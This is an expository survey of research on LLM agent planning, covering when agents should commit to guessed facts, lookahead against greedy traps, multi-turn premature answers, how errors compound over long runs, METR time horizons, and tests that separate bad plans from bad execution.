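Success rates hardly differed between the two strategies. All the planners solved 99% or 100% of the problems. The PDDL writers solved at least 97% with DeepSeek and Gemini, and 73% to 76% with Qwen, which often wrote faulty PDDL under either strategy.

Without statistics, committing planners made 3% to 19% fewer calls than cautious ones and failed far more often. With statistics, they made 41% to 43% fewer calls. Among PDDL writers, committing reduced calls by 23% to 47%. DeepSeek's cautious PDDL writer failed fairly often, but nearly always because it left the agent's old location in the file, an error unrelated to guessing.

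Common sense helped the ALFWorld planners in much the same way. With DeepSeek, committing cut calls per problem from 5.69 to 3.81, while failed attempts rose from 1.33 to 2.83. With Qwen, calls fell from 5.89 to 3.67 and failed attempts rose from 0.14 to 2.67. On the ten problems Gemini attempted, the committing planner needed slightly more calls than the cautious one. The PDDL writers did poorly in ALFWorld whichever strategy they used, solving between 26% and 75% of the problems with DeepSeek and Qwen.

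The saving of about 40% could come from the statistics themselves or from planning ahead without checking, because the cautious methods never received the statistics. Huang and colleagues count any use of an unobserved fact as commitment, even using it to choose which door to try first. An agent that used the statistics only to make such choices, and still checked each room before planning further, might save many of the same calls with fewer failures, but the study did not test this.

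### Where committing breaks even

Committing saves model calls but causes more failed actions than caution does. Dividing the calls saved by the extra failures gives the break-even point, the harm per failure, measured in calls, at which the two approaches are equally good. For the Coin Collector planners with statistics, committing is better if a failed action does less harm than about 1.1 to 1.4 extra calls, depending on the model. Without statistics, the limit is between 0.05 and 0.3 calls, so committing can be worse even when a failure does very little harm.

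The limit with statistics is well below the 2.9 calls from the route calculation, probably because the statistics cover little of the map. Five of the ten statistics describe connections that are unlikely to exist. The other five describe likely connections, which form routes of at most two moves, such as from room 3 through room 8 to room 5. Any longer route needs at least one connection that the planner has to guess with weaker support.

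The results by route length fit this explanation. Averaged over the three models, the break-even cost is 1.6 calls for two-move routes and 1.9 for three-move routes, but 0.6 for four moves and 1.0 for five or six. The last two figures come from only 13 and 15 problems, but they suggest that the advantage of committing to longer plans depends on the later guesses being as good as the early ones.

### Probabilities that models treat almost as facts

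When the models writing PDDL received the statistics, more of the unobserved connections in their files came from the list, and the models relied far more on the highly probable connections. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models treat the supplied probabilities nearly as facts.

That evidence is weaker than it sounds. Ordinary PDDL can't express that a connection exists 83% of the time, because a file either includes the connection or omits it. A PDDL writer told to fill in missing facts should include a connection that probable. The models also distinguished between high and low probabilities, as they should.

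Gemini-3-Flash's results are better evidence of overconfidence. When the model was given the floor-plan statistics, its failures from contradicting a known connection rose from 0.47 to 0.79 per problem. In some cases it reasserted a likely connection after observing that it was absent, although the observation should have overridden the general statistic.

All the supplied probabilities were accurate, because the researchers calculated them from the test problems. The study therefore doesn't measure what happens when the probabilities are wrong. An agent that relies on an outdated site map could do much worse than these results suggest.

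### Choosing one step at a time can also commit too early

A planner that decides only its next action can still make a choice that it can't easily undo. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, studied this in knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as links between entities, which an agent follows to answer a question. For example, an agent may need to find the country where a film's director was born. The film's "country" link looks promising because it matches the question, but it leads to the country that produced the film. The agent should first follow the link to the director.

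A policy is greedy if it always takes the action with the best immediate score. Such a policy can fail completely. If action a scores higher than action b, but a leads to a dead end and b leads, one step later, to a reward of M, the greedy agent gets nothing, however large M is. Beam search, which keeps the B best partial routes instead of one, has the same weakness, because it discards the right first move if B dead ends score higher.

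This only shows what can happen in the worst case, so the experiments matter more. They measured how often agents fell into traps, meaning first moves with a high immediate score and a poor final outcome. Greedy agents fell into one 55.6% of the time and recovered from their first error in only 5.4% of cases. Beam search fell into traps more often (71.9%) but recovered somewhat more often (11.4%). All the strategies performed equally well when forced to start with a correct move, and all of them failed when forced to start with a trap.

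Their remedy, FLARE (Future-aware LookAhead with Reward Estimation), works like this:

1. A language model proposes a small number of possible actions.
2. The agent simulates what would follow, three steps deep by default. It spends more simulations on actions that have led to good results or that it has rarely tried.
3. A language model scores whole simulated routes by comparing them with one another.
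4. Each first action receives the average score of the routes that begin with it.
5. The agent takes the best action and repeats the process from the new state.

FLARE reduced the rate of falling into traps to 17.8% and raised the recovery rate to 29.7%. On CWQ, the harder of the two question sets in the trap analysis, it raised average accuracy from 59.8% with greedy choices to 71.8%. In ALFWorld, a ReAct agent succeeded 61.3% of the time on its own and 77.8% with FLARE. A similar tree search that carried out its whole plan without replanning reached 73.5%, so most of the gain seems to come from looking ahead, and less from replanning after each action.

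However, FLARE has to predict what an action will lead to. In the knowledge-graph experiments, the agent had part of the graph that was guaranteed to contain a route to the answer. In Coin Collector, a simulated walk through unseen rooms would be a series of guesses. Lookahead helps a planner use facts it already has, but the planner still has to explore to learn new ones. A three-step lookahead can also miss a reward four steps away, for the same reason that a greedy policy misses one two steps away.

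The paper's title also overstates the results. Wang and colleagues classify ordinary step-by-step reasoning as greedy, but a model that works through the consequences of several options before acting is doing a form of lookahead in text. They tested Llama 3.1, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, none of which is a reasoning model, so newer models may fall into these traps less often.

### Answering before the facts arrive

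In conversations, the user often supplies the missing facts, and a model can commit to an answer before it has them. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took tasks with complete instructions and had a simulated user reveal the instructions piece by piece. In one task, the user first asks how long it will be until Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, he wants 60, and 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the last message might say three hours, but the correct answer is five because 8 snowballs melt for every 20 he makes.

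Across 15 models and six types of task, including coding, database queries and summaries, average performance fell by 39% when the instructions arrived in pieces over several messages. Putting the same pieces in a single message preserved 95.1% of the original performance, so the rewording explains little of the drop. The best runs were only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did no better. They wrote longer replies, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

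According to the 2026 version of the paper, a model could attempt an answer at every turn and received credit for its best attempt, so a wrong early guess could lower the score only by affecting what came later. Some early answers were also reasonable, because nobody had told the model that more information was coming.

A model's early answers apparently can hurt its later ones. When the user ended a conversation by restating every piece of the task in a single message, GPT-4o scored 76.6% on four of the tasks, compared with 90.9% when it received the same list in a new conversation. It had all the facts both times, so something in the earlier exchange lowered its score. Laban and colleagues found that models relied too much on their own earlier attempts. Conversations with the earliest answer attempts also scored much lower than those with the latest, 30.9 against 64.4. This is only a correlation,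 and the kinds of task that invite early answers may also be harder.

Newer models have improved somewhat. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

The loss also depends on the task. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) applied the same method to questions that require several facts from a document collection. The ten models tested, which included GPT-5.6 Luna, lost 11.7% on average when the search used everything the user had said, and 16.3% when it used only the latest message. Part of this loss came from the search rather than the model, because a partial question can retrieve the wrong documents.

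Letting the model ask questions does not fully solve the problem, because it also has to determine when it has asked enough. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, built problems in which the number of missing facts is known exactly. Suppose an animal that can swim must be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Asking whether it has gills is enough to identify a shark, but confirming that it is a turtle takes three questions, about gills, eggs and feathers.

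The models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash, recognised that something was missing but underestimated how much. In logic problems with two missing facts, they guessed too low about four times as often as too high. They also often stopped asking questions before they had enough information to determine a solution. The models solved the logic problems when given the missing facts, so poor reasoning was not the cause.

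In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), turning on extended reasoning improved all five model families that offered the option, by 7 to 14 percentage points, but the gains were smallest on tests of whether a model refrains from acting too soon. Training can change this habit. The method in *Found in Conversation* (2026), which teaches a model, among other things, to defer its answer until it has the whole task, raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on gradually revealed tasks from 44.7% to 71.7%. At least in that small model, much of the accuracy lost when tasks were revealed gradually was not due to a fixed limit on ability.

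### Commitment inside small transformers

A transformer, the type of network behind these language models, processes text through a stack of layers before it produces each token. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) studied two small models, Gemma 2 2B with 26 layers and Llama 3.2 1B with 16, looking for decisions that form in an early layer and that no later layer corrects.

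In one experiment, Gemma had to complete a verse after a line ending in "about". Jacopin suppressed the model's internal features for words that rhyme with "about" and added a feature for "around" at one position in the prompt at a time. The probability of "around" rose to 46% when the feature was added at the last position, but stayed near one in 20 million at every other position. Adding a contradictory feature in layers 23 to 25, at up to twice the strength, did not reverse the choice.

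The other experiment tested Llama's recall of facts. Jacopin replaced the model's internal representation of the subject, for instance swapping one car maker for another. This changed the predicted answer in 22.5% of cases when done in the first four layers, but in none of 596 cases when done in the last four. That may only mean that the model had already passed the information on to the place where it writes the answer.

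Neither experiment provides much evidence about agents. The last position in the prompt comes immediately before the model writes the rhyme, so this is hardly long-range planning. Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku selects a rhyme at the line break, before it writes the line, but Jacopin reports in a July 2026 correction that the same intervention at the line break has no effect in the small models. Both tasks also resemble simple retrieval, and Jacopin acknowledges that transformers may generally refine a strong signal instead of reversing it.

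An agent's plan, by contrast, spans many tokens and often many calls. The model runs through all its layers again for each token, with any new observations in its context, so it can revise a plan even if it can't revise a token partway through the layers. When agents stick to a bad plan, the cause is more likely to be the plan's text in their context than the mechanism Jacopin describes.

### When to plan ahead and when to look

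Planning far ahead makes sense when the planner's guesses are well supported and a failed action is easy to undo. Huang and colleagues give the example of an agent on a website with a known structure, where a wrong click does little harm. They recommend looking first in laboratory work, where an error may ruin a sample. They haven't tested either recommendation outside their simulated worlds.

As a middle course, an agent can start by committing and become cautious after a set number of failures. Huang and colleagues tried this with the Coin Collector statistics, and the planners had about 1.0 to 1.1 failed attempts and made 2.7 to 3.0 model calls per problem. Of the three strategies, this one gives the best trade-off if a failed action counts about as much as one model call. Full commitment is better if a failure counts for less than about half a call, and caution is better if it counts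 for more than about one and a half. Letting the model decide when to be cautious worked less well. With the statistics available, it behaved almost exactly like a committing planner.

How much to plan before looking can also differ from one step to the next. A travel-booking agent can safely plan to search for flights, compare prices and ask for approval before it knows any of the prices. It should choose a flight only after the search returns, and check the passenger's name just before paying. Developers should build such checks into the program, since agents often don't inspect the current state on their own.

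If an agent has already committed to a wrong answer, adding the missing fact to the same conversation may not correct it. Laban's team recommends having the model summarise all the user's requests and starting a new conversation from the summary. The summary should leave out the agent's old guesses or label them as guesses.

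## Calculating how one error spreads through later steps

The route through the unmapped building had at most six links. An agent on a real task may take hundreds of steps, so even a small error rate per step can make at least one error likely.

### Error rates and the length of a run

Suppose each step is correct with probability p, the steps are independent, and one error ruins the whole run. The probability of completing t steps is then p^t. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and taking logarithms gives the horizon length, the number of steps a model can complete without error at that rate:

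H = ln(s) / ln(p).

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive this formula and round the result up to a whole step.

| Accuracy per step | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 steps | 5 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps | 23 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 224 steps |

When the error rate e = 1 − p is small, the 50% horizon is about 0.69/e, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks minor on a test of single steps, but it makes the horizon ten times as long. Scores on short tasks can therefore suggest that progress is slowing while the length of task a model can complete keeps growing, which is the illusion in the paper's title.

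### Repairing errors along the way

The formula assumes that nobody ever fixes an error. If steps fail at rate e and the agent catches and fixes a fraction r of the failures in time, lasting errors occur at rate e(1 − r). For example, if 5% of steps fail and the agent fixes 80% of those failures, only 1% of steps leave a lasting error. The chance of success over 50 steps then rises from 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8% to 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%.

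This calculation assumes that the check never makes a correct step wrong. If it does so for 1% of correct steps, the rate of lasting errors nearly doubles to 1.95%, and the success rate over 50 steps falls to 37%.

The agent also has to repair the error before later steps use the faulty result. The errors it misses are probably the silent ones, like those in the Mara plan.

### Which steps an error reaches

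The p^t formula treats every step as essential to the result. To see where a particular error goes, draw an arrow from each step to every step that uses its output. Here are the Mara plan and the earlier plan for finding the statistics of two Super Bowl quarterbacks:

```
search (#E1) --> list (#E2) --> count (#E3) --> answer

               +--> quarterback 1 (#E2) --> statistics (#E4) --+
teams (#E1) ---|                                               |--> answer
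               +--> quarterback 2 (#E3) --> statistics (#E5) --+
```

An error can affect any step further along the arrows. In the Mara plan, a bad search affects the list, the count and the answer, but a miscount affects only the answer. In the Super Bowl plan, naming the wrong quarterback for the first team affects that player's statistics and the answer, but not the other player's statistics.

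If each step is right 95% of the time when its inputs are right, #E4 is correct with probability 0.95³ ≈ 86%, because #E4 and the two steps it depends on must all be right. The answer depends on all six steps, so it is correct with probability 0.95⁶ ≈ 74%. The exponent is the number of steps that must be right to produce a result, which may be much smaller than the number of steps in the run.

*Dude, Where's My State?* (Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) measured how far errors spread on graphs the researchers had generated. Each task had 64 steps. At each step, the model added a new number to two results chosen at random from the previous 16, and kept the last four digits. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 made no errors when the prompt listed all 16 results. The researchers then listed only the latest eight and gave the models no way to recover the rest.

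Accuracy was 0.161, or about 10 correct answers out of 64. If a missing input had caused an error only in its own step, accuracy would have been 0.36, or about 23 correct answers. The first nine steps could never lack an input, because at most eight results existed before them, so nearly every later answer must have been wrong. In one run with 12 results listed, 19 errors came from missing inputs and another 26 from correct arithmetic on wrong inputs.

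The collapse happens because each step in the graph uses two earlier results, so each result feeds about two later steps on average. One wrong result leads to about two more, and those lead to about four, until most of the steps are wrong. In a chain like the Mara plan, each result feeds only one step, so an error persists but doesn't multiply.

Some steps can also reduce or remove the effect of an earlier error. When the models had to find the largest number instead of the sum, accuracy with eight results listed was 0.770, because a missing number changes the answer only if it was the largest. In the Mara plan, the two false assumptions partly cancelled each other out.

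Repair also takes more work when steps are densely connected, because an agent has to redo every step that a lost result depends on. In the graphs that Mehrotra and colleagues used, rebuilding a result took 13 steps on average for a chain, 38.5 when each step used two earlier results, and 45.3 when each used four. They also ran 88 tests in which a model chose which results to look up and a program did the arithmetic. The models recovered the lost result in 69 tests, always with the fewest possible lookups, and stopped too early in the other 19.

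### Errors that make later errors more likely

The arrows show only which results a step is supposed to use. A model usually reads the whole history, including earlier mistakes that have nothing to do with the current step. Sinha and colleagues tested whether the presence of those mistakes alone harms later steps.

Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The words served as the plan, so the model didn't have to make one. This design was meant partly to settle a dispute over long puzzles, which the next section covers. An update counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

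Nearly all the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested got the first turn right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate of about 4.5% per turn would produce that result, but the model's error rate on the first turn was much lower, so its updates became less accurate as the run went on.

A model's accuracy could fall over many turns because the context grows longer or because its earlier errors lead to more errors. To separate the two explanations, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, larger models did better, and those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect. As the share of errors in the history rose, even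 these models became less accurate.

Self-conditioning is a model's tendency to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors. Increasing model size fixed the problem with long contexts but not self-conditioning. Training teaches a language model to predict a likely continuation, and a history full of errors is likely to continue with more errors.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with thinking turned on, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving the task, may weaken its tendency to continue a pattern. These models also work out each turn without their earlier reasoning in the context, and their new reasoning didn't refer to previous answers. Removing the history helped the other models too, but telling them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

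That result is encouraging, but it comes from one family of models on one simple task. In the conversation tests described earlier, the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost as much accuracy as the other models when instructions arrived in pieces.

Self-conditioning doesn't change the odds of a perfect run, because the first error has already ended it. It matters when agents repair their errors and carry on. Take the 50-step run in which 5% of steps fail and the agent repairs 80% of the failures. Suppose the first failure, even if repaired, stays in the context and doubles the later failure rate to 10%. The chance of success is then

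0.95⁵⁰ + 0.04 · (0.98⁵⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰) / (0.98 − 0.95) ≈ 46%,

compared with 61% if the rate had stayed at 5%. The first term covers runs with no failure at all. The second adds up the runs in which the first failure happens at some step and the agent repairs it (5% × 80% = 4%), after which each step has a 98% chance of leaving no lasting error. The doubling is an invented figure, and a repaired error may do less harm than the uncorrected ones in the experiment. Still, it is a reason to remove failed attempts from the context once the agent has fixed them.

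### How many steps models can carry out

Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and found the longest list each model could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, answering directly, could not get past six words. Among models that reasoned first, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 words, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176.

By the p^t formula, Claude 4 Sonnet's result corresponds to about one lasting error per 2,000 steps and GPT-5's to about one per 10,000. These rates leave out any errors the models caught while reasoning. The task is easier than most long tasks because a model can split a sum into groups and add them in any order. The four models that reasoned before answering all date from 2025.

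A single error rate can also hide large differences between the parts of a step. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to update a counter, copy a code, add two numbers and report whether the code had appeared before. Errors in spotting duplicates rose from 0.0019 per step before step 200 to 0.011 after it. The model made no errors in updating the counter in 8,000 steps over 20 runs.

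The rise doesn't mean the model got worse at the same task. Repeats of codes from 150 or 300 records earlier could occur only late in the run, and the model missed 28 of 160 of those. It missed no more of the short-distance repeats after step 200 than before. But it also wrongly reported 39 new codes as duplicates in the second half, compared with one in the first, perhaps because it had many more codes to confuse them with.

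Serval then added 10 to the counter once in the model's history. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. Each update was correct, so this was an inherited error, not self-conditioning. When a reminder of the true count preceded each later message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps. But adding a block of irrelevant text before each record made the counter fail in every run, as did adding a list of the codes already seen, although the list reduced errors with duplicates.

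### Errors carried in an agent's notes

An agent's notes can make an error much harder to correct. *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) gives the example of someone buying 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2. A false claim that the pens cost $27 leads the model to a total of $55 instead of $46. The model then starts a new session with only a short note from the first one. It gets a message showing where the mistake was but not the right answer.

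No model recovered the correct total when the note contained only the conclusions, but models from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Opus 4.8 recovered it every time when the note contained the items and prices instead. Part of this is true by definition, as Kwon acknowledges, because nobody can recalculate a total without the prices. Models' responses without the prices are less predictable. With only the wrong total in its note, Grok 4.3 repeated it 57% of the time and declined to answer the other 43%, while Llama 3.1 8B mostly declined.

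The same pattern appeared on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents that scores the final state of a database. Across eight models, agents carried out the corrected exchange 76% of the time when their notes contained the customer's request, but 6% of the time when the notes contained the wrong exchange the agent had chosen. In another test, the models had only the bad note and had to take some action. When they could transfer the customer to a person, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 never made the wrong exchange. Without that option, GPT-5.4 made it 79% of the time and Opus 4.8 made it 4% of the time.

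Kwon also reports that when an agent writes each new note from the previous one, a single error whose source is missing spoils more and more later steps. Naming the error doesn't help unless the correction also supplies the answer. The agents in these tests couldn't look anything up. An agent that still has the original document can return to it, but only if something prompts it to. For the Mara question, an agent can drop the scene with the dog when a user objects if its notes list the scenes, but not if they contain only "two rescues".

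### Inherited errors in data analysis

Long data analysis has the same structure, since later questions build on tables and definitions from earlier ones. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turned public notebooks from Kaggle, a data-science competition site, into 68 tasks with 2,225 requests in total. On average, each request depends on 2.9 earlier ones and comes 11.3 requests after them. The agents wrote and ran code in a notebook that kept its contents throughout the task.

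Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 48.45% of answers correct on average, followed by GPT-5.4 with 43.50%. Average accuracy across the five models tested fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenth of a task. Some of that fall was not caused by inherited errors, because later requests were often harder in themselves. For example, some required the agent to return to an earlier version of the analysis or to combine several versions.

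Classifying the errors gives more direct evidence of cascades. Xu and colleagues had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, label the wrong answers and checked a sample by hand. Forgotten information, use of the wrong version and inherited errors together made up 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi K2.6's. Inherited errors, where the agent handled the current request correctly but relied on faulty earlier results, were the largest of these groups. The agents also took fewer steps per request as a task went on, which gave them fewer chances to notice that an old table was wrong.

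If faulty tables cause later failures, deleting the tables might help. The researchers cleared the notebook's stored results once, partway through each task, so that the agent had to rebuild them from the conversation. Accuracy improved slightly on tasks where the agent had been doing badly and fell substantially where it had been doing well. They conclude that a reset removes useful results along with corrupted ones.

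That may be right, but chance would produce a similar pattern. The researchers grouped the tasks by their scores on the same requests in the run without a reset. Unusually low scores tend to rise on a second run, and unusually high scores tend to fall, even if nothing changes. A second run without a reset would show how much of the difference the reset caused.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of whole tasks instead of counting steps. It estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating an agent's success rate to that time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. Task length here indicates difficulty, and the agent usually works several times faster than the person.

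METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, from August 2025, a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to test it properly.

METR released its latest results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new task set adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that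 the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The growth rate is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times are systematically off by as much as individual people differ, the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

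### Is the risk of failure constant?

At first, METR's results look like p^t with minutes in place of steps. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent has a constant hazard rate, or the same chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person. If so, the 50% horizon H acts as a half-life, and the chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/H).

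Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a second parameter, k:

P(success) = 0.5^((t/H)^k).

A constant hazard rate means k = 1. The estimates for AI agents cluster around 0.6, which means that the risk per minute falls as a task goes on. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the two versions predict:

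| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 93% | 84% |
| 40 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 80 hours | 25% | 35% |
| 160 hours | 6% | 20% |

The difference is largest when high reliability is required. Under a constant hazard rate, this agent would complete 35-minute tasks 99% of the time, but with k = 0.6 it would achieve that success rate only on tasks of up to about two minutes. METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that nobody really knows the 99% horizons, although much useful work needs that level of reliability.

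The hazard rate can fall even if agents don't become more careful as they work, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. An agent that has got far into a task is probably working on an easier one. GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours fit this explanation. According to METR, it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, all six would have the same outcome on only about 3% of tasks.

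*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a rating of its difficulty, like a chess player's rating. This explains the data about as well as assuming a chain of equally risky subtasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that the difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, which would be strange if every minute carried the same risk. METR's curves are therefore weak evidence of how errors spread within a run.

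### Why small errors don't doom long runs

If each step has a fixed chance of failing, p^t shrinks towards zero, and some people have concluded that language models can't do long tasks. Sinha and colleagues compare their own assumptions, a constant error rate and no self-correction, to those in a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, each based on the text so far.)

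The formula is correct under those assumptions, but it doesn't show how soon an agent will fail. Small errors haven't prevented long runs. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the 50% horizon grew roughly 17-fold, from a little over two hours to about 40, in little more than a year. Suppose a 40-hour task takes an agent 1,000 actions, all of them necessary. To succeed half the time, it can make no more than about one lasting error per 1,440 actions. It could do this by rarely making errors, or by making an error in 5% of its actions and repairing 98.6% of those errors.

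However, growing horizons don't show that cascades have stopped. At the 50% horizon, half the attempts still fail, and cascades may cause many of those failures. METR's main tasks also have clear criteria that a program can check, so an agent can often test its own work and find its errors. In LongDS-Bench, by contrast, nobody told the agents that an earlier answer was wrong, and they kept building on it.

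A long time horizon also doesn't guarantee success on a long series of short tasks. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. An agent that solves 99% of these problems would almost never get all 1,000 right, since 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.004%. If each problem used the previous answer, a single early error could make nearly all the answers wrong.

Errors are likely to be hardest to repair in open-ended tasks like those in METR's November update. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. Poor judgement is a different fault from a cascade, but it makes a cascade harder to stop, because an agent that can't tell a bad result from a good one has no reason to repair it.

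## Telling a bad plan from bad execution

An agent that fails a task may have followed a bad plan or carried out a good one badly. The success rate doesn't show which, and a better planner won't fix execution errors such as clicking the wrong button.

### The substitution test

A tester can separate the two faults by replacing one part of the agent at a time. In one run, the agent's executor gets a plan that the tester knows to be good. In another, the agent's own plan goes to an executor that reliably does what each step says. The tester also runs the agent unchanged and, as a control, combines the good plan with the reliable executor. This invented table shows how many of 100 tasks might succeed:

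| Where the fault lies | Agent unchanged | Good plan, agent's executor | Agent's plan, reliable executor | Good plan, reliable executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 50 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Executor | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Both, on unrelated tasks | 25 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Both, on the same tasks | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| The tasks or the test itself | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If only the planner or only the executor is faulty, replacing the faulty part solves every task. The results are harder to interpret when both fail. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, the planner writes a workable plan for 50 and the executor can carry out a good plan for 50. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, the agent solves about 25 tasks, and replacing either part doubles that. But if both parts fail on the same 50 tasks, replacing only one changes nothing because the other still fails. A tester who only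 tried supplying good plans would then wrongly conclude that the planner was not at fault. Without a control that replaces both parts, the tester also couldn't distinguish this case from one in which half the tasks are impossible or the supposedly good plans are wrong.

In the Mara example, someone who follows the keyword plan exactly still answers two instead of three, so the plan is at fault. If the model is then given the plan to look for events and still misses the scene with the guard, its execution is at fault too. The substitute executor has to be literal as well as reliable, because a person who noticed the guard while searching for the word "save" might unintentionally repair the plan and make the planner look better than it is.

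In formal planning tasks, a classical planner can supply good plans and a simulator can carry out any plan exactly. Goebel and Zips (2025), in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, gave nine models 93 PDDL tasks and ran their plans in a simulator, so every failure came from the plan rather than its execution. OpenAI's o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking did best, each solving 63.4%. Execution fidelity, the share of planned actions that could be carried out, was 73.4% for o1 but only 51.1% for Claude, possibly in part because o1 sometimes declared a task unsolvable and wrote no plan. These models are now old, but the method still works. It is also useful to run a classical planner on the same tasks as a control, since the classical planner Fast Downward found no plan for two of them.

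### Web agents with human-written plans

Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, ran half of the substitution test on 104 tasks on live websites. Human experts had already marked the points that each task must pass through. The researchers had a model turn these points into short plans, then corrected the plans by hand. An executor model worked through each plan by clicking, typing and opening links, while a separate model call checked whether each step had achieved its purpose.

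With these human-written plans, GPT-5-nano completed 36.4% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 17.3%. All three are small, cheap models, and they received each page only as text.

The executor clearly caused many of the failures. GPT-5-nano's actions changed nothing on the page 34.2% of the time, and when it tried to open a link directly, the page didn't exist 32% of the time. Surface cues can mislead an executor as well as a planner. In one case, the agent had to filter job listings by the "Safety" department but clicked a button labelled "Safety", which led to a page about the company's safety practices.

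The same study compared plans in plain English with plans in a PDDL-like notation, such as (search "red t-shirt"), (filter_by_price "low"), (select_top_result). The table gives the averages for GPT-5-nano.

| | Human plan | Plain English | PDDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in the plan | 3.0 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| Actions taken to carry it out | 7.1 | 11.9 | 8.9 |
| Steps with no counterpart in the human plan | – | 29.4% | 15.4% |

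The PDDL plans worked nearly as well as the human ones and better than those in plain English, probably because the notation kept the planner from adding details about pages it hadn't seen. Formal checking can't explain the result. The model wrote the plan first, and a second call was then told to write preconditions and effects consistent with it, so they couldn't reveal a mistake in the plan.

Aghzal and colleagues conclude that execution is the main bottleneck. It is certainly a serious one, since even good plans failed most of the time. But the planner may also be failing on the tasks the executor can't complete, in which case replacing its plan with a human one would make just as little difference. Testing this would require someone to carry out the models' plans reliably. Having a person follow the human plans would also have shown how many tasks were still possible, since live websites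 change. The scores are approximate because GPT-5-nano judged whether each task had succeeded, and the researchers agreed with 43 of the 50 verdicts they checked.

GPT-5-nano succeeded substantially more often after one round of replanning, although its new plans were less like the human ones. In the PDDL version, the share of human steps missing from the plan rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. Some of that rise may come from the prompt, which told the model to list only the remaining steps if it kept the original plan. Similarity to a human plan is therefore a poor way to judge a revised plan.

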